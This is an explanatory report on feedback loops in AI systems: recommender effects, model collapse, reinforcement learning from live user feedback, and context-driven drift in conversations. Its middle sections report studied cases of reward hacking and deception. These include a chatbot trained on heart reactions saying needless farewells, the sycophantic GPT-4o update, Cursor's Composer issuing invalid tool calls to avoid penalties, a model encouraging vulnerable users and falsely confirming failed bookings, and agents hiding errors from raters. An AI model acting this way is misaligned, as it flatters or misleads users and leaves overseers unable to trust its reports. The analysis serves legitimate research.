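Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content, which gave them few chances to reveal their interest in it. They call such feedback self-censoring. The reminders acted as forced exploration, and the recommender learned from how users responded. In support of this, categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain a larger share of the feed afterwards. Viewing of live streams, which lie outside the short-video recommender, did not change.

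Randomisation provides convincing evidence of the lasting rise in use, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in the feed rose by 3.9 per cent relative to the control group, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 per cent. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so extra viewing at night could have changed the mix of content on its own. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A direct test of the explanation would need a third group that received the reminders but whose reactions to them were not fed to the recommender.

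If the explanation is right, correcting an exposure bias was bad for people who wanted to sleep. The recommender's earlier inaccuracy had partly protected them, and the correction made it better at finding videos they would watch.

### Why studies of narrowing disagree

Evidence on whether recommendations narrow or polarise their users is mixed. Among the studies Jiang and colleagues review, a 2014 analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens by Tien Nguyen and colleagues found that both the recommended films and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) linked online services to greater political polarisation, but also to more exposure to the side users liked less. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) found that on Facebook, people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. Several other studies of online news found little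 sign of filter bubbles.

Experiments that changed users' feeds have found limited effects on attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose ten readers each read one book in a different genre, and a recommender then persuades all ten to read the same bestseller as well. Each person's reading is now twice as varied, but half of all the reading is of a single book. Researchers would find broadening if they studied individuals, but concentration if they studied the whole market. Similarly, people can see more articles from the opposing side and still move further apart in their views, because reading an argument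 doesn't necessarily persuade them.

MovieLens users may have become more selective as they got older or learned what they liked, with or without recommendations. The Guess experiment avoids this problem by randomising users, but three months with a different feed can't undo years of earlier recommendations, and the treated users' friends still had the usual algorithm. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that changing a person's feed has little short-term effect on polarisation, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had ever used the algorithm. Luo and colleagues also note that recent field experiments found different effects on variety for different algorithms.

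### When a model amplifies its training data

A generative model affects later training data more directly than a recommender, because people publish its output. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, use photo tags as an example. Suppose a dataset contains tagged pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes nurses from doctors. A model that always chooses the likeliest tag labels every new picture "nurse". If the dataset doubles in size by adding these pictures, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that chooses "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time makes more mistakes on individual pictures, but keeps the share at 67 per cent.

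Bias grows, then, when a model's output differs systematically from its training data. Write δ for the largest gap that training introduces, and suppose people add m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled examples in each round. In the long run, the dataset inherits a fraction k/(m + k) of the model's bias b, and training adds up to δ. At worst, b = δ + bk/(m + k), which gives

b = δ(m + k)/m.

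The bias can grow to five times δ if models label 80 per cent of new examples, but only to twice δ if they label half. Human examples limit the growth, and so does a model that reproduces its training data faithfully.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this by repeatedly retraining models. In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even with 80 per cent model-labelled data. Accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. Results were much worse for a model that labelled people's sex in pictures of activities such as cooking. In the activities they tracked, 70 per cent of the people in the original data were women, but the first model labelled 90 per cent as women. After 16 rounds it labelled 97 per cent as women, or 95 per cent if humans supplied half of the new labels. For activities with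 a male majority, the share of people labelled as men grew.

The researchers also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own sentence completions. When the model used beam search, a method that looks for highly probable sequences, the average number of quotation marks per completion (a sign of repetitive text) rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it drew words at random from the more likely ones, weighted by probability, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. This suggests that the nearly uniform output of models trained using RLHF with a weak KL penalty can make a feedback loop less stable.

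### Model collapse and the human share

In 2024, Shumailov et al. reported that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose parts of the original distribution and degenerate, an effect that became known as model collapse. The same year, other researchers, including Gerstgrasser et al. and Bertrand et al., replied that retaining human data or adding more of it can keep the loop stable.

Hardt gives a simple version of the argument. Assume that each new model learns its training data perfectly, and that a fixed share h of the data is human while the latest model writes the rest. Then

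next model = h × human distribution + (1 − h) × current model.

The next model's deviation from the human distribution is therefore 1 − h times the current model's. If 10 per cent of the data is human (h = 0.1), the deviation shrinks by 10 per cent each round, and about 12 per cent of it (0.9²⁰) remains after 20 rounds. If people choose a certain word 20 per cent of the time and the first model chooses it 40 per cent of the time, the model after 20 rounds chooses it about 22 per cent of the time.

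With no human data, the deviation does not change. A perfect learner with unlimited data neither improves nor collapses when it trains on its own output. Collapse must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out, such as finite samples or a preference for likely outputs.

The human share can shrink towards zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. If the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the deviation after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, which approaches zero. If the share is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the deviation remains permanently. Hardt's general condition is that the sum of the human shares over all rounds must grow without limit.

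### What finite samples change

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a dialect expression, and each model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences contains the expression is 37 per cent. If none does, the next model and its successors never use it. Common expressions last longer, but their frequencies also drift at random. A larger sample slows these changes, but some expressions will always be rare enough to disappear.

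If people write 100 of the 1,000 sentences in each round, a lost expression can return. Those 100 sentences have about a 10 per cent chance of including it in any round, so it will be missing for about ten rounds on average. Human data therefore prevents permanent loss, but a small amount doesn't keep rare expressions in every version.

The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a style's share of the training data. People use this style in half of their texts. The first model learns from 1,000 human texts, and each later round either adds another 1,000 texts or substitutes them for earlier ones.

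| Later training data | First model | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's texts only | 1.6 | 7.0 | One style disappears |
| 10% new human texts, 90% from the latest model | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| All earlier texts plus 1,000 from the latest model | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last row shows why keeping old data works even if nobody adds new human texts. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so its random errors matter less, and the total effect of the errors from all batches stays limited.

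If the first model is systematically wrong, keeping all the data preserves its mistakes, just as it would preserve human writing. Suppose the original pool is flawed text the size of one later batch, and a tenth of each later batch is human-written. After 20 rounds, about 77 per cent of the original deviation remains, compared with 12 per cent if the developer discards old data each round. A developer who wants to keep old data should therefore check where it came from.

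### When people select the training data

In the examples so far, nobody chose which outputs to keep, but in practice people tend to publish the ones they like. Wei and colleagues proved that an early favourite can then crowd out everything else. They also tested this with image and text generators in their October 2026 paper, using a formula in place of real users.

In the main experiment, a model generated 10,000 pictures from ten categories in each round, and simulated users selected 5,000 for training. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90 per cent of the training data came from a balanced set of real pictures, all ten categories kept nearly equal shares, whichever of the two the users initially preferred.

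The simulated users were extremely selective. The formula gave a picture that fully matched their preference about 150 times the weight of one that didn't match it at all. Their preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round. Varying this rate left the basic result unchanged, so the takeover seems to come mainly from strong selection. The experiment does not show how much difference changing preferences make.

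Wei and colleagues also observed stability well beyond what they proved. With such selective users, their theorem guarantees a single outcome only if less than about one ten-billionth of the training data is synthetic, but the system was stable when 10 per cent was synthetic. They acknowledge that the theorem's constants describe the worst case. These constants make the guarantee useless as a practical guide here, so a developer would have to find a safe mixture by experiment.

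The choice of real pictures matters as well as their number. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four categories to keep at least 8 per cent of the output. When a balanced set of real pictures made up half of the data, all four fell short, at 5.9 to 7.7 per cent. A set chosen to protect these categories kept all four above 8 per cent while making up only a third of the data. It cost about 7 per cent more than the balanced set, because the researchers assumed that pictures in these categories were expensive to collect.

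### How much of the web models write

The human-written share of real training data is hard to know, so researchers have measured the web instead. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use for training. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites that models had mostly written. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined newly published websites. The marketing agency Graphite examined articles, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

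| Source | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly AI-written English prose | January–July 2026 | At least 20.9% |
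| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, AI-written or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | English articles written primarily by AI | Year to early 2026 | Near 50% |

Much of the variation comes from whether researchers count all existing pages or only new ones. An archive holds many pages from before ChatGPT, so its AI share is lower than the share among new pages and can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has barely changed for more than a year. The figure for dated pages should be treated with some caution, since only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date and the Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset of the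 web.

The gap between 24 and 10 per cent is harder to explain, because both teams used the same archive and had one detector in common. Visokay and colleagues correct for the detectors' mistakes, while Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages flagged. The shared detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. If it wrongly flags human-written pages at that rate, it would have to miss about six in ten AI pages to flag only 10 per cent when the true share was 24. The gap may therefore also reflect differences in which pages the teams counted, such as Visokay and colleagues' 500-character minimum.

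AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central ones, such as Wix and the Internet Archive. A developer who favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less of it. Filtering for well-formed prose may help less. Even after He and Govindan kept only pages that passed a quality filter designed for language-model training data, they found that at least a fifth of the remaining sites were mostly written by models.

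Even Graphite's figure is far below the 90 per cent in the mixture example. If half of each round's data were human, the deviation would take three rounds, instead of about 20, to fall to 12.5 per cent. This assumes that human writing stays the same while people read and use AI text. The web shows signs of becoming less varied. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written and AI-assisted websites were 33 per cent more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were. They found no significant evidence that writing styles had converged or that factual errors had become more common as AI text spread.

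## Training on feedback from live users

Users' reactions to a deployed model can affect its next version within hours, whereas text on the web may take months after publication to reach a model's training data. The reactions also concern the model's own answers, so developers can use them directly as a reward.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

In standard RLHF, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. A live user usually sees one answer and may click thumbs-up, keep an edit, type an annoyed reply or do nothing. The developer converts these reactions into scores and trains the model to produce answers that score higher. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this appeals to companies because the data are free, they allow continuous training, and satisfied users are good for business.

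Training a reward model on single rated answers instead of side-by-side comparisons in itself makes it only slightly less accurate. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took an existing set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on whole pairs. But the labels came from raters whose job was to judge quality, so the test doesn't show that ordinary users' clicks measure quality.

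The developer also has to decide how much each reaction is worth. With Cursor's Tab model, for example, a programmer accepts a code suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

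0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25 per cent and otherwise staying silent. Developers don't have to program this rule, but they do have to decide that one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers who typed as much as before would have accepted about as many suggestions and dismissed fewer.

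### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to an answer. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one, but Han and colleagues at Meta preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts were more closely associated with users returning. When the share of a new user's first-day messages that earned hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both click hearts and return.

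The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. They checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users gave hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

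| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1 to 19 per cent, but this assumes that every prompt is independent. One person may send many prompts, so the interval may be too narrow. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, though the larger one is much less likely to be.

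The last row of the table shows reward hacking. People often click a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one in the training data. *CharacterFlywheel* reports the same pattern with thumbs-up. The model trained on hearts learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and got a farewell at every turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward.

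The farewells explain little of the rise in hearts, though. Even if the extra messages containing "bye" still earned hearts at twice the usual rate, increasing their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would add only about 2 per cent to the total. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It is harder to say whether this change was an improvement, because the heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Users also can't express displeasure with a heart, so the log doesn't show whether those who clicked nothing were irritated or contented.

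Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a smaller weight. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, so that a useless reply cannot earn a high reward by being charming.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta saw the needless farewells in an experiment, but a similar mistake by OpenAI reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

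OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward gives 1 to a candid answer and 0 to a flattering one, while a new signal gives them 0 and 2. If the new signal has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.4. If a second change adds another signal with the same scores and weight, the primary reward's share falls to three-fifths, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. OpenAI did not publish its actual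 weights. Its explanation, which it called an early assessment, doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The results were good, but the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the model had just been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. If users' clicks favour flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. OpenAI's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched anyway because users seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

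By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from early usage and feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to add an opt-in trial phase for users.

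OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight, which would create its own incentive.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, whereas Cursor can release a new version of its Composer coding model every five hours. Jackson and colleagues call Cursor's method real-time RL and justify it on the grounds that users are hard to simulate. A developer can closely reproduce the computer where a coding model runs commands, but not the person directing the model.

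Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before answers was 10.3 per cent shorter. These gains are modest, and they give no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster answers may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned two ways to cheat. It has to issue a tool call in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks that it would probably fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and Composer succeeds a fifth of the time. An attempt with valid calls then scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt incurs no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

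The second way was subtler, because the behaviour is often useful. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a loss by doing nothing, but there the designers had chosen the point at which making no suggestion should score better than making one. Composer's incentive to hold back never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

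SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and had renamed it Grok Build by 30 November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor's accounts of its training predate the new name, so current practice may differ.

It is unclear how many other companies train this way. The developers of Tab described their frequent releases as unusual and wrote that most providers used fixed datasets or paid raters. King and colleagues found that six large companies appear to train on chats by default, but this doesn't show which of them turn users' reactions into rewards. SpaceX's AI division presented Grok 4.5 in July 2026 as a model trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but that description doesn't specify whether the training used live feedback.

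### Serving users or changing them

In all three cases, developers hoped that a higher reward would mean the model was serving its users better, but a model could also raise its reward by making its users easier to please.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) illustrate this argument with a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by improving its predictions, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that clicks become easier to predict. If training fails to connect an action with a benefit that arrives later, the incentive to change users exists but stays hidden from the system. A change in the training method can then reveal it.

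Their simplest test asks a learner to predict two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 2 per round. One that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but has no error on the first, so its total is about 1.25.

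Learners that adjusted their guesses to reduce the current error almost never discovered the distorted guess. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The distorted guess often spread, because learners that used it had lower errors when they were compared. In a simulated news service, the same selection method made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase it.

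A company that tests several versions on users and keeps the one with the best figures may also pick a version that won because of how it changed those users. This can happen if the trial lasts long enough for users to change, even if each version learned only from immediate reactions.

A system trained directly for long-term results needs no such selection. Suppose an invoice assistant satisfies owners who like brief reminders 90 per cent of the time and owners who like formal ones 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that it can change an owner's preference from formal to brief with one pushy answer, which has a 30 per cent chance of pleasing them. If the developer counts only the next request, giving the owner a formal reminder is better, with an expected 0.6 satisfied requests against 0.3. Over two requests, the strategies tie at 1.2. Over ten, changing the owner's preference gives 8.4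 and continuing with formal reminders gives 6.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues demonstrated this incentive in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their simulated users behaved more predictably when they held certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them toward those tastes. The table gives the average total engagement with the items users chose, scored by three sets of tastes: those they held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

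| What the recommender aimed for | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored best on the usual measure, shown in the first column, but its recommendations scored slightly below zero when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and kept users much closer to both of the other sets of tastes.

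Users' original tastes are a crude standard because people also change for good reasons, and Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that keeps everyone as they were. They also deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would do better by shifting users' tastes, so the experiment can't show how often real recommenders shift them.

Their argument complicates OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. That signal can detect harm that appears after a user rates a response, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings missed. But it also rewards a model for changing what satisfies people, so a developer who uses it needs to measure whether users are changing, and in which direction.

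### Singling out users who are easy to influence

Even a reward for the next click can favour mistreating people if some of them respond well to it. Williams and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B, a small language model, over repeated rounds of feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. When these users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them, although it had already been safety-trained and had almost always behaved well at first.

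The researchers then made only some of the users easy to influence. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while others came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and continued to advise everyone else properly. When the descriptions did not mention gullibility, it still told the two groups apart by using other cues.

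Telling users apart in this way earns the highest possible reward, because encouraging everyone would displease the other 98 per cent. Paid raters are harder to target than users because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge an answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A user's messages, and any memory the chatbot keeps of them, reveal a good deal about the person who will give the feedback.

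Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. If a model misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues had limited success with two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering helped more, but it could teach the model subtler tricks. Before training, another language model reviewed the conversations and removed those it considered harmful. In one task, the booking software always failed, but users saw only the chat. Without the filter, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With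 it, the model stopped lying and learned to talk them out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. Training still discouraged the model from admitting the failure because users rated that poorly.

These experiments used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that their result holds if even a small minority of real users resemble the simulated ones, which is plausible. Real feedback may also be too sparse for a model to learn from. If vulnerable people make up 2 per cent of users and click hearts as rarely as Meta's users do, a million messages will yield only about 20 hearts from them, but a billion will yield about 20,000. The danger therefore probably grows with the size of the service and with how often it asks for ratings.

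### What raters cannot see

The false booking confirmations earned good ratings because users couldn't see that the booking had failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for RLHF in general. Its example is an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who sees only a log.

Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to repair it. If the installation works half of the time, an agent that reports errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.

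If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater has to guess what happened. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried, which has a payoff of 0. Such a log then appears to have an expected payoff of −0.6, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. RLHF will train the agent to hide errors, even though the rater wants honest reports and has made no mistake about anything in the log. Reporting errors would look better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83 per cent.

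If more suspicious raters doubt that a quiet installation succeeded, the agent may instead fill the log with details they would rather not read, to prove that it did the work. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan, co-author Scott Emmons compared the two failures to childhood chores. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch makes the room look cleaner than it is. A child who carries a broom through the living room while their parents watch television shows that they are working, but takes longer and annoys their parents.

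Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't, the model must show at least one of these failures relative to a model that does what the rater wants. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, because trial and error is enough to find behaviour that looks good.

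RLHF can work better when the training algorithm takes into account what the rater was able to see. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted version found it in three, once by luck. The adjustment requires a good model of the rater's beliefs. Even with one, the rater's choices sometimes don't reveal what the rater wants. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the choices can't show whether the rater values those two outcomes differently.

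### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated benchmark just gets a higher score, whereas in production, they write, "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must make the model better.

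That condition is hard to meet, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Cursor's own examples give the argument limited support. Users presumably disliked a coding assistant that kept asking questions, but the reward did not reflect this. Cursor found the problem in live use only by tracking the editing rate, a statistic that the reward left out.

The argument is strongest where users can check the result soon and have a reason to do so. A programmer can run the code, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit breaks something, the programmer will probably undo it or complain, which lowers the reward. But code with a security flaw may run perfectly and stay in the project for months, which counts in the model's favour until somebody discovers the flaw.

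Users can also expose problems that a company's tests miss. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update after only two days of wider use. But the A/B test had also involved real users, and their ratings had helped to get the model released. When people rate an answer that agrees with them, they can't see the more candid answer they might have received, and they may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good. The travellers in the booking task, for example, would have rated the conversation long before they reached the airport and had reason to complain.

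Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background for hours, so that users judge a finished result instead of individual edits. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It will be clearer if the result is easy to check, as when a program can be run against a thorough set of tests. But users will also see less of how the agent reached the result, which is the situation Lang and colleagues warn about. To compensate, a developer could collect some ratings later, such as after a booked flight has left or after code has been in use for a month. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap ratings with a smaller number from people who inspect the full record of what the model did.

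## Feedback loops within a conversation

A user and a model can influence each other within a conversation, even though the model's weights stay fixed. Each reply and the user's response to it become part of the context, and the next reply depends on both. In Dean and colleagues' notation, the context is the model's state, and every message updates it.

### A suspicion that hardens on both sides

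Suppose a client is three weeks late paying a small business, and the owner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the client is stalling. The owner mentions this to a chatbot, which calls the suspicion reasonable and lists common signs of stalling, but no innocent explanations. The owner treats the reply as evidence that would be twice as likely if the suspicion were true than if it were false, so by Bayes' rule their confidence rises to 57 per cent.

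The owner now writes as if the matter were almost settled, and pastes in the client's one curt email but not the two friendly ones. The model's context therefore contains a firmer claim, one-sided evidence and its own earlier agreement, all of which make it more likely to agree again. It does, and the owner's confidence rises to 73 per cent.

Next, the owner asks for a stern letter and tells the chatbot not to make excuses for the client. This instruction alters the model's input again and prevents the owner from hearing an innocent explanation from this chatbot. The draft calls the delay deliberate, and after reading it the owner reaches 84 per cent.

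The chatbot adds that the client's staff will probably cover for their boss, so the owner gives less weight to anything they say. The client's bookkeeper then phones to explain that she has been in hospital. Such a call is four times as likely if the client is innocent, and at full weight it would lower the owner's confidence to 57 per cent. The owner gives it half weight, as if it were only twice as likely, so the owner's confidence falls only to 73 per cent.

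The chatbot would also have agreed with the opposite suspicion, so its replies were not evidence. An owner who recognised this would have stayed at 40 per cent until the call and then dropped to 14 per cent.

### How far context moves a model's answers

A tester can check whether the model's views have also hardened by asking it the same question before and after a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this before-and-after comparison with two kinds of task. In one, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In the other, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also gave models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, much as picking a vegan restaurant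 implies some support for veganism.

| Model | Task | Stated answers that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | Reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |

The percentages count how often a model switched between two opposing answers, not how strongly it held either one. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side during debates. Actions changed as well, and Claude's tool choices changed more often than its stated answers. When one model tried to persuade another, statements mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the exchange grew longer.

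These rates probably overstate how easily an ordinary chat would change a model's answer. The researchers chose debate questions on which models tend to disagree, including safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. A model may also change its answer by chance. Each model debated another model, not a person, so the experiment measures only one side of the loop between a model and a person.

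It is also unclear how much the accumulation of text matters. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 per cent of a selected set of 30 cases with conservative texts. Hiding the 200 sentences most relevant to the question made no difference, which Geng and colleagues take as a sign that the overall framing causes the change. But when Grok 4 was given only the ten most relevant sentences, it still changed its answer in 77 per cent of cases. A few sentences may be enough to signal the text's political leaning, in which case the other 80,000 words add little.

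Newer models vary widely on a related test. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of real coding sessions and asked models unrelated questions at each point, such as which programming language they liked best. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but name Python after a long session. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant's manner, and compared them with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, the score fell by at least 0.3. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

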